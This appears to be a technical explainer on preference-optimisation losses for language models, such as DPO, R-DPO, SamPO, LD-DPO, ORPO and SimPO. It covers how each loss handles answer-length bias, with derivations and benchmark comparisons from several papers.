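A weaker push against rejected responses may have its own drawback, since Wang and colleagues found that this push can be useful late in training. They also modified several training methods to vary the strength of the pushes toward preferred responses and against rejected ones over time. The modified methods outperformed the originals in preference training, reasoning and tool use, which suggests that the best balance depends on the stage of training as well as on the gradients of each pair.

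## How does R-DPO stop DPO from producing longer answers?

R-DPO penalises the model by a fixed amount for every token it generates. In the loss, this penalty becomes a constant offset that gives less weight to pairs whose chosen response is longer.

### Verbosity under DPO

Park and colleagues measured response length in tokens on two public sets of human preferences: Anthropic's dialogues with an assistant and a set of Reddit post summaries. In both, the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

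| Dataset | Chosen, mean | Rejected, mean | Chosen, median | Rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

DPO models trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than almost anything in the data. The answers also got longer as β got smaller.

Even a gap of four tokens can cause this, because a low β magnifies it. Suppose judges reward length at a rate of b per token. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the dialogue data with length as the only feature gives b ≈ 2 · E[d] / E[d²], where d is the chosen length minus the rejected length. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, b is about 0.0007.

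The optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(b/β) for every token. With β at 0.1, this increases the probability by less than 1% per token, but over 300 tokens it compounds to a factor of about 8. The lengths in the dialogue data have a standard deviation close to their mean, as in an exponential distribution. If the reference model's answer lengths are distributed this way with a mean of 80 tokens, the optimal policy's answers average 90 tokens with β at 0.5 and about 180 with β at 0.1. With β at 0.05, the average grows without limit. This rough calculation gives the right trend and about the right size of effect.

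### Deriving the length term

R-DPO adds a length penalty to the objective that DPO starts from, then follows the same derivation. The reward r is still the one that explains the judges' choices, including any preference they have for long answers.

1. **Subtract a price per token from the reward.** The objective becomes

   maximise E[ r(x, y) − α|y| ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

2. **Solve for the best policy.** It has the same form as before, with the reduced reward in the exponent:

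   π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x)

3. **Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms moves the length penalty to the other side, where it has a plus sign:

   r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

4. **Insert this into the Bradley-Terry model.** Z(x) cancels as usual, but the lengths don't:

   L_R-DPO = −E[ log σ( m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ) ]

This derivation has no gap, unlike CPO's Theorem 1, and it also works for any other penalty that can be computed from the response. R-DPO is the same as plain DPO with a reference model that favours short answers. This model multiplies the original reference probability of a response by exp(−α/β) for each token. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that factor is 0.90.

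If judges overrate answers by b per token, setting α = b cancels the bias exactly. A larger α biases the policy toward shorter answers even when the extra length does no harm.

### Why the plus sign is correct

Training can lower the R-DPO loss only by changing m, because the lengths of both responses are fixed in the data. So R-DPO doesn't reward length, even though the sign of the length term makes the loss smaller when the chosen response is longer.

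The sum of m and the length term has to account for the observed preference. When the chosen response is longer, the length term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. The policy needs a larger margin when the chosen response is shorter, to offset the length term. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the same explanation in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*.

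The table shows the effect for α = 0.01 and a length difference of 80 tokens. The last column is the margin at which the policy correctly represents a reward difference of 1.

| Chosen response | Length term | Loss at start | Weight at start | Margin for a reward difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens longer | +0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 80 tokens shorter | −0.8 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 1.8 |

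With β at 0.1, the target shift in log-odds towards the chosen response under R-DPO is 2 if that response is longer than the rejected one and 18 if it is shorter. Under plain DPO, the target is 10 in both cases.

### Shorter answers at little cost in quality

Park and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on both datasets. They sampled 256 answers from each model, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the chosen response in the dataset. R-DPO's answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's, but much shorter than DPO's.

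At the same β, R-DPO's win rate was slightly higher than DPO's on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is a good result for R-DPO because GPT-4 as a judge is biased towards long answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers.

The larger gains appear when the models' answers have the same average length: R-DPO beat DPO by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, well beyond the sampling error of about 3 points on each win rate. However, Park and colleagues had to use a β of 0.5 to shorten DPO's answers to that length, which also limits everything else the model could learn from the preferences. The comparison therefore shows that a length term is a much better way to shorten answers than a high β, but it doesn't show that R-DPO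 improves answers by 20%.

R-DPO made less difference in a smaller test with Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback with α at 0.05, R-DPO scored 6.50 on MT-Bench, against 6.48 for DPO. Its answers had an average length of 269, against 276 for DPO and 252 for the SFT model.

Shorter answers aren't necessarily more accurate. In one published sample, a user asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The DPO model's answer is a rambling passage about buying a driver's manual on Amazon. The R-DPO model's answer is brief, but it says renters need a licence and 2.5 years of driving experience, a condition that seems to be made up. GPT-4 still rated this answer above the one in the dataset.

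### Which settings did the experiments use?

The paper gives conflicting values for several settings.

| Setting | Value in one passage | Value elsewhere in the paper | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| α for summaries | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.02 and 0.05 | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| α for the two-epoch dialogue run | 0.1 | 0.005 and 0.01 for other dialogue runs | 0.01 |
| β for the R-DPO models in the equal-length comparison | 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 for all runs | 0.05 and 0.1 |
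| GPT-4 version used as judge | June 2023 | November 2023 preview | Unclear |

The lengths in the data support the smaller values of α. Two summaries of the same post typically differ by about 19 tokens, if their lengths are independent. With α at 0.05, the length term is then about 1, a moderate correction. With α at 0.5 it would be about 10, and pairs with a longer chosen summary would have almost no weight. The same reasoning favours 0.01 over 0.1 for dialogue, where the typical difference is about 100 tokens. (The captions of the sample dialogues give yet another value, 0.05.)

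Even α = 0.01 is about 14 times the estimated bias of 0.0007 in the dialogue data. With this α and β = 0.1, the optimal R-DPO policy would write answers averaging about ten tokens under the earlier assumptions. The trained models wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model, so one pass over the data left them far from that optimum. The formula for the optimal policy is therefore a poor guide to the answer length a given α will produce, and α has to be tuned by experiment.

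### Length, KL divergence and early convergence

The R-DPO experiments suggest that a policy can move far from the reference model without becoming verbose. In DPO, a lower β increases both answer length and KL divergence from the reference model. R-DPO models with a low β wrote answers as short as those of DPO models with β at 0.5, but had significantly higher KL divergence and higher win rates.

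Park and colleagues also offer an explanation for DPO's early convergence, in which win rates on the dialogue data peak after a few hundred updates. They trained for two epochs with β at 0.1. Within the first tenth of an epoch, DPO's win rate peaked and its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. R-DPO's win rate improved steadily and ended above DPO's, with answers about half as long as DPO's and less than 40% of its KL divergence.

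Their explanation is that DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which GPT-4 rates highly, and then fails to learn subtler features of quality. This is plausible, but R-DPO's lower KL divergence could also explain its steadier progress. A DPO run with β high enough to match that KL divergence would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

Park and colleagues also examined the implicit reward as a possible source of the extra length. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. They conclude that the bias appears when the implicit reward is applied to answers unlike the training data.

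Some of this correlation would appear in any trained model. The log-ratio of policy to reference probability at each position, averaged over the policy's own samples, is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The implicit reward adds up these log-ratios, so it tends to grow with answer length even if the model has no bias towards long answers.

### Other ways to reduce the effect of length

Several alternatives to R-DPO change how the loss counts tokens instead of adding a length penalty. The table shows the value inside the log-sigmoid for a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200, after training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The policy has not learned any difference in quality between them. β is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

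| Method | How it counts tokens | Value inside the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Adds up all log-ratios | 0.2 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | Adds up all log-ratios, then adds the length term | 1.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | Averages the log-ratios of each response | 0 |
| SamPO | Adds up 200 randomly chosen log-ratios from each response | 0 on average |
| LD-DPO, δ = 0.5 | Halves the log-ratios after token 200 | 0.1 |

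When the chosen response is longer, its extra tokens alone make DPO give the pair less weight, as if the model had already partly learned it. Normalisation and SamPO remove this effect, and LD-DPO reduces it. R-DPO keeps the effect and adds a larger constant, which lowers the pair's weight further.

### Length-normalised DPO

The simplest alternative divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

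m_norm = β · [ (1/|y_w|) · log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − (1/|y_l|) · log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

This is SimPO's per-token average with the reference model added back. An average is much smaller than a sum, so β has to be larger. A common choice is 5. At the start of training, this gives a 50-token response the same push as plain DPO with β at 0.1, and a 200-token response a quarter of that push.

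Unlike R-DPO, normalisation changes the direction of the gradient. In the example, the update raises the chosen log-probability with a weight of 5 × 0.5 / 300 = 0.0083 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of 0.0125. If a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, these weights make the two effects about equally strong. Chen and colleagues seek the same balance in their reward calibration by measuring the gradients.

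Length normalisation doesn't guarantee short answers, because a model can still learn to give the detail that judges like. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), two of the three models trained with length-normalised DPO had a higher raw win rate than length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (30.6% against 28.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), which suggests their answers were still fairly long.

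### SamPO: comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that verbosity comes from the loss as well as from the labels. Their method, SamPO, takes the length T of the shorter response and draws T token positions at random from each response. It adds up the log-ratios at those positions only:

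m_SamPO = β Σ_{t ∈ S_w} log( π_θ(y_w,t) / π_ref(y_w,t) ) − β Σ_{t ∈ S_l} log( π_θ(y_l,t) / π_ref(y_l,t) )

S_w and S_l are the two sets of token positions, resampled at every step. Each token's probability still depends on the full text before it. On average, the margin equals βT times the difference between the two responses' mean log-ratios. SamPO is therefore close to length-normalised DPO with a β that grows with the length of the shorter response, plus random noise.

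Lu and colleagues' better argument for SamPO is that the gradient of a longer response sums terms from more tokens. They also say that a longer chosen response contributes more to the gradient because its reward is overestimated. This is backwards, because DPO gives less weight to a pair as its margin grows.

Their best evidence comes from splitting UltraFeedback by length. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model separately on 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was always longer, on 27,000 in which it was always shorter, and on the full dataset. The scores are averages over five benchmarks. Before preference training, the model averaged 49.7.

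| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO seriously damaged the model when the chosen response in every training pair was the shorter one, cutting its IFEval score from 37 to 6. SamPO prevented most of this damage, though the model's average score was no higher than before training. R-DPO gives extra weight to such pairs, so a large α might cause similar damage on ordinary data, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

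On the full dataset, the Tulu model had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with SamPO, compared with 15.0% with DPO, and its average answer fell from 372 to 339 tokens. The SFT model averaged 262, so much of the extra length remained. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, human annotators judged 78% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72% of DPO's.

Lu and colleagues also tried R-DPO, which they call "length-normed DPO" although it doesn't normalise anything. On the dialogue data, it shortened the answers only from 250 to 246 tokens, which conflicts with Park and colleagues' results. But the table gives the same length, 246.28, for an unrelated method, so the figure may be a copying error.

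### LD-DPO: discounting the tail

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, discount only the part of the longer response that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. If T is the shorter length, LD-DPO replaces each response's log-probability with

Σ_{t ≤ T} log p(y_t) + δ · Σ_{t > T} log p(y_t)

where p(y_t) is the probability of token t given the text before it, and δ lies between 0 and 1. (The paper writes α for δ.) With δ = 1 the method is plain DPO, and with δ = 0 it ignores the tail completely.

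The theoretical argument for LD-DPO uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the responses' probabilities. These derivatives are larger for longer, less probable responses, but DPO's coefficients for the two log-probabilities are equal in size. Cho and colleagues' argument about unbounded updates has the same weakness.

The experiments are more convincing. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with average answer lengths in tokens in brackets.

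| Model | Before | DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 23.5% (452) | 25.5% (487) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% (326) | 40.2% (393) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 34.1% (373) | 35.6% (437) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the models' answers before preference training, and R-DPO shortened answers nearly as much. The gains in win rate probably make LD-DPO look better than it is, because Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of δ for each model and chose the best, while SamPO has no such setting to tune. With 805 questions, the win rates also have a sampling error of about 1.7 points.

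They attribute verbosity mainly to the push towards long chosen responses and expect the push against rejected ones to matter less. Their own test on Llama 3 contradicts this, because discounting only the chosen responses shortened DPO's answers by 41 tokens, about the same as the 42 tokens from discounting only the rejected ones.

One possible reason is the stop token at the end of each response. Lowering the likelihood of a long rejected response also lowers the likelihood of its stop token, so the model may learn to keep going. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) saw a strong form of this effect with a related loss. When training lowered the likelihood of most reference answers, the model repeated itself endlessly until the researchers excluded the stop token from the loss.

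### Repeated training makes the problem worse

Length grows faster when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds. In the second and third rounds, they used a reward model to label pairs of the current model's answers. Without a length term, the chat model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged about 5,600 characters after the third round, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's.

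They then added the R-DPO term with α at 0.02 from the second round onwards. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. The raw win rate against GPT-4 fell from 57.6% to 50.3%, but the length-controlled rate rose from 45.5% to 50.5%. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores rose as well, from 6.41 to 7.02 and from 18.1% to 20.7%. (The text says that the length-controlled rate without the penalty was 12%. The tables show that it was 12 points below the raw rate.)

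A length penalty is useful when training runs over several rounds. Each round's longer answers become the next round's training data, so a small bias toward length in the reward model can compound.

### What developers use now

Length normalisation is the most common of these methods in recent work. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used it with β at 5 to train models to write long answers from given facts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it to compare preference datasets across several open models, including OLMo 2 and Apertus. (It describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, but the original loss sums over tokens.)

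The method appears in at least four studies from the autumn of 2026. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses it with β at 5 to keep length from influencing reward gaps. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same settings for OLMo 2, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same loss for a smaller OLMo model. Yuan normalised by length because the model could otherwise have told the long analytical answers from their shortened copies by length alone.

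Software support probably contributes to this. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers length normalisation as a built-in loss but does not list R-DPO or SamPO. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to write their own version of SamPO to use it as a baseline.

Swift, another training library, offers LD-DPO as an option. According to its documentation, the discount applies to tokens beyond the two responses' "shared prefix", but the method discounts tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. Two responses often diverge within a few words, so the shared prefix can be much shorter than that.

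Developers can also control length through the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose preference data had a strong length bias. In a fifth of the pairs labelled by GPT, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. With α at 0.01, R-DPO would give such a pair a starting weight of 0.005, so the pair would have almost no effect on training. Olmo's developers applied length control during DPO and accepted some loss of performance to get more concise answers.

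### When does length control remove wanted detail?

A length penalty discourages useful content as well as padding. In the experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the score on GSM8K was 73.7% after the first round, which had no penalty. It fell to 66.4% in the second round, when the penalty began, and to 65.8% in the third. Worked solutions need space, so the penalty may have weakened the model's reasoning. But there are no GSM8K scores for repeated training without the penalty, so the repeated training could have caused the drop.

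Lu and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they trained a model with SimPO on the dialogue data. Its answers averaged 15 tokens. In one example, it wrote only "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links." GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a model may get a high win rate from a judge even when its answers leave out content.

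LD-DPO can also correct for length too strongly. On Llama 3, quality was highest at δ = 0.5 and declined as δ approached 0, while the answers got only slightly shorter. The last part of a long response evidently contains some of what judges value.

Length control is especially risky when the chosen responses are already shorter. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a Llama model to answer multiple-choice questions about stories from its earlier training. The chosen responses averaged 61 words, while the rejected ones, which the model itself generated, averaged 135. Two-thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct.

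| Training | Accuracy | Average answer, words |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 28 |
| DPO, end of training | 54.6% | 15 |
| SamPO, end of training | 57.3% | 2 |
| Style-debiased DPO, best checkpoint | 59.2% | 200 |

SamPO's answers shrank to just the chosen option, while the most accurate model recalled the story and gave reasons before choosing. Its training reversed the preference on pairs whose rejected response was correct and weighted the pairs so that differences in style would cancel out. SamPO's gain of 1.1 points may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the style-debiased method varied by 1.75 points.

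R-DPO would probably have been a poor choice here. Nearly all the chosen responses were shorter, so a positive α would have increased the weight of nearly every pair and pushed the model further towards short answers. In Yuan's data, R-DPO would cause the opposite problem by reducing the weight of the pairs that teach the model to include numbers and dates.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the token count with a score from a model trained to recognise verbosity. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) change the data instead. They point out that collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove a length bias, because length either predicts the winner directly or correlates with real differences in quality. So they add "ties", pairs of equally good responses that differ in a feature such as length, and pick each winner at random.

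If the model gives one response in a tied pair a higher implicit reward, training on the tie brings the two rewards closer together. This effect disappears once the rewards are equal, whereas R-DPO applies the same length penalty whether or not the model is still biased. Ties with a large gap in implicit reward have the strongest effect, and choosing these reduced the bias as much as using a larger random sample. Ties are difficult to make for length because it is hard to lengthen or shorten an answer without changing its quality.

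## Do these variants beat DPO in controlled comparisons?

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, data and settings. A controlled comparison trains the same starting model on the same preference pairs with each loss. In these comparisons, R-DPO shows no reliable difference from DPO on chat tasks, and CPO usually does worse than DPO. None of them includes RPO, so most of their evidence on the supervised term comes from losses that also drop the reference model.

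### ORPO and SimPO

Two further losses appear in nearly every comparison. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) trains in one stage, on a supervised loss plus a term that compares the odds of the two responses:

L_ORPO = −E[ log p_w + ω · log σ( log( p_w / (1 − p_w) ) − log( p_l / (1 − p_l) ) ) ]

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, and ω is the weight of the preference part.

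SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the gap to exceed a fixed margin γ. It has no reference model and no supervised term:

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ ) ]

### Results in chat

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used nine losses to train two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the "Base" versions, they fine-tuned the raw model themselves, then applied each loss to the UltraFeedback preference pairs. The "Instruct" versions had already been tuned by their developers. For these, the researchers sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair. They later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model.

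In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with many of the same losses on the same Instruct data and added Gemma-2-9B. Their own method is a version of SimPO whose margin varies from pair to pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Source | Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 17.4 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
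| | Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| | Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| | Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |
| | Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 48.2 | 48.0 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 53.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct | 20.3 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| | Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2 | 40.3 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 43.8 |
| | Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 51.9 | 51.6 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 55.6 |
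| | Gemma-2-Instruct | 70.4 | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 72.4 |

R-DPO is ahead of DPO in five rows and behind in four, with an average lead of 0.2 points. Each win rate has a sampling error of about one point, so these results provide no evidence that the length term improves answers of a given length.

Meng and colleagues may have missed R-DPO's best settings, even though they tried 12 combinations of α and β for it and only three values of β for DPO. Their smallest α was 0.05, while Park and colleagues probably used 0.01 for dialogue. With α at 0.05, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one has a starting weight of 0.007 instead of 0.5, so it hardly affects training.

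CPO and ORPO score below DPO in eight of the nine rows, often by more than 10 points. The exception is Mistral-Instruct in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where CPO leads DPO by 5.9 points. DPO reached only 20.3% there, barely above the starting model's 19.0%, whereas Meng and colleagues got 26.8% with DPO. The 6.5-point gap between the two DPO results is larger than CPO's lead, so that lead may only reflect a poor DPO run.

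CPO had less tuning than it needed, too. Both groups tried three values of β but kept the supervised weight at 1.

SimPO leads DPO in every row, by 2 to 10 points. One of the two groups developed SimPO and the other based its method on it, so both had reason to tune it well. Better labels mattered at least as much as the loss. Labels from the stronger reward model raised DPO's score on Llama-3-Instruct by 7.9 points, while SimPO had gained 4.4 points over DPO on the original labels.

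### CPO's longer answers

The raw win rates for Llama-3-Instruct reveal how much CPO benefits from length. Wu and colleagues report these figures:

| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | DPO | R-DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled | 40.2% | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Raw | 38.1% | 37.3% | 34.4% |

Controlling for length raises the scores of DPO and R-DPO by 2 to 3 points but lowers CPO's by nearly 5. CPO's raw score is therefore partly due to the judge's bias toward long answers. Meng and colleagues measured average answer length in characters and found that CPO's answers were longer.

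| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 1,477 | 1,335 | 1,827 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,808 | 1,784 | 3,245 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,585 | 1,529 | 2,495 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,883 | 1,854 | 2,166 |

CPO's answers are 15 to 79% longer than DPO's. This fits the analysis of CPO's loss, in which dropping the reference model acts like R-DPO's length term with the sign reversed. The supervised term evidently did not cancel that effect. R-DPO's answers are shorter than DPO's in all four cases, but only by 1 to 10%.

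Length doesn't account for the whole gap in quality, because DPO also has a higher raw win rate than CPO on Llama-3-Instruct, even though longer answers helped CPO.

Mistral-Instruct is the only model on which there is good evidence that CPO beats DPO. Meng and colleagues reported scores of 22.6% for CPO, 21.0% for SimPO and 16.3% for DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. They suspect that CPO led SimPO because its answers were 50% longer and the benchmark did not adjust for length. But CPO also led on a length-controlled version of Arena-Hard, where Wu and colleagues reported 21.4% for CPO, 19.8% for SimPO and 13.7% for DPO.

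(For Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues print two different scores for CPO, 10.8% and 12.3%. Their two tables seem to have rotated the results of three losses. Both figures are far below DPO's 18.2%.)

### Mathematics after chat training

The supervised term looks better on tests of skills that models don't learn from the preference data. Meng and colleagues also tested their chat models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

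| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 33.1 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

On three of the four models, DPO lost between 6 and 19 points, while CPO and ORPO lost at most 4 and sometimes improved. R-DPO scored below DPO on three of the four, perhaps because its length penalty discourages worked solutions.

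In an experiment that isolates the supervised term, Meng and colleagues added it to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct with the better labels. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The term kept the model closer to its starting point in both mathematics and chat.

A smaller learning rate gave a better compromise between win rate and accuracy than the supervised term did. With half the usual rate and no supervised term, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 44.6% and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K, against 4.6 points for the version with the term. The two losses were measured on different forms of GSM8K, one with worked examples in the prompt and one without. But the smaller learning rate was tested on the form where ordinary SimPO lost more, 21 points against 13 on the other.

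This result is stronger evidence against a heavy supervised term than a light one. In the 2026 weight sweep by Yuan, Yu and colleagues, the best weight for chat was only 0.03, and it slightly improved DPO. On Gemma-2-9B there was no drop in GSM8K score for the term to prevent, since SimPO kept the starting model's score at all three learning rates that Meng and colleagues tried.

### Which later results are independent?

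At least one of the several tables that look like replications of these results reuses the same trained models. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, retrained SimPO but downloaded Meng and colleagues' released models for the other eight losses. Their Arena-Hard scores for those eight models are the published ones. They reran AlpacaEval 2 with a different version of the AI judge, but the new scores for the downloaded models add no evidence about how training with each loss turns out.

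With the original judge, R-DPO led DPO by 0.5 points on Mistral-Instruct, but with the new one, it trailed the same DPO model by 3.9 points. On Llama-3-Instruct, its lead grew from 0.8 to 2.4 points. So the choice of judge can reverse gaps of this size between two losses.

Wu and colleagues say that they tuned and trained each baseline themselves, so their results are a partial replication. They share the training data, the benchmarks and most of the search ranges with the earlier work. (They print R-DPO's length term with a minus sign, which would reward longer answers. This is probably a misprint, because their R-DPO model for Llama shows no sign of extra length.)

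Both groups also tried SimPO without length normalisation on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 19.1%, and Wu and colleagues got 30.5%. Wu and colleagues mention that the starting models had since been updated, but the untrained model's score differed by only 2 points, so most of the 11-point difference probably comes from the settings. That 11-point difference is larger than most of the differences between losses in either paper.

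### Moving the supervised term into its own stage

With a one-stage loss such as ORPO, a model learns to imitate the chosen responses and to prefer them over the rejected ones at the same time. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether it is better to do these in sequence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, either directly from the base model or after a separate SFT stage on the same dataset. After the SFT stage, they ran ORPO both with and without its supervised term.

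| Starting point | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | ORPO with the supervised term | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| After SFT | ORPO with the supervised term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| After SFT | ORPO without the supervised term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Moving the supervised term into its own stage closed the whole gap to DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and about three-quarters of it on Arena-Hard. The second and third rows give the most informative comparison, because both runs start from a fine-tuned model. Keeping the term in the loss lowered the score by 10.7 points.

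ORPO weights its supervised term very heavily, which probably explains the size of this effect. Suppose the typical token probability is 0.5 in both responses and ω = 1. At the start of training, the preference term then pushes up the chosen response's average log-probability with a coefficient of 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1. The supervised term also has a coefficient of 1, so the two pushes are equally strong. In the experiments where adding a term to DPO was useful, the added term's push was 1 to 10% of the preference push.

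Gorbatovski and colleagues tried values of ω from 0.1 to 1. The best was 1, which gives the supervised term its smallest share in that range, but they didn't test a share as small as 10%. This may also be why their result differs from that of Pang and colleagues, who found that SFT before DPO could not replace a supervised term in mathematics. Pang and colleagues used a term about a tenth as strong, and on a different task.

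ORPO also has no equivalent of DPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the difference in log-odds by β, so that β = 1 gives the original loss. Tuning it raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by a further 3.5 points.

The comparison covered eight losses in two stages, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. DPO, ORPO, SimPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared loss) hardly differed once tuned in the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, these four scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, with confidence intervals of about two points either way. On Reddit summaries, with a smaller Llama model, all four won between 90% and 92% of comparisons with reference summaries.

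Models trained with the other four losses, which treat each response separately instead of comparing the two, scored lower on Arena-Hard, between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, only this one separates the scores so well, so the chance of such a result by luck is 1 in 70. Results on a 3-billion-parameter model were less clear.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a loss of the second kind keeps raising the probability of the chosen response even when the model already ranks the pair correctly, which uses capacity that harder pairs need. A supervised term does this too, so this could also explain its poor results in chat. They did not test this explanation on CPO, R-DPO or DPO with an added term.

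For most losses, a separate fine-tuning stage on 5 to 10% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, was enough to reach 95% of the score obtained with the full set.

Their comparison leaves out methods that need more than preference pairs, such as Triple Preference Optimization, which also learns from a third, "gold" response.

### Twenty losses on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems, and the trained models were also tested on GSM8K. Li trained the model with each loss using five random seeds.

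With 19 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, without this correction.

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | p-value against DPO | 95% interval for the difference, points |
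|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | 0.013 | +1.3 to +6.9 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | 0.019 | +0.8 to +6.9 |
| CPO | 51.43% | 1.57 | 0.22 | −1.2 to +4.6 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
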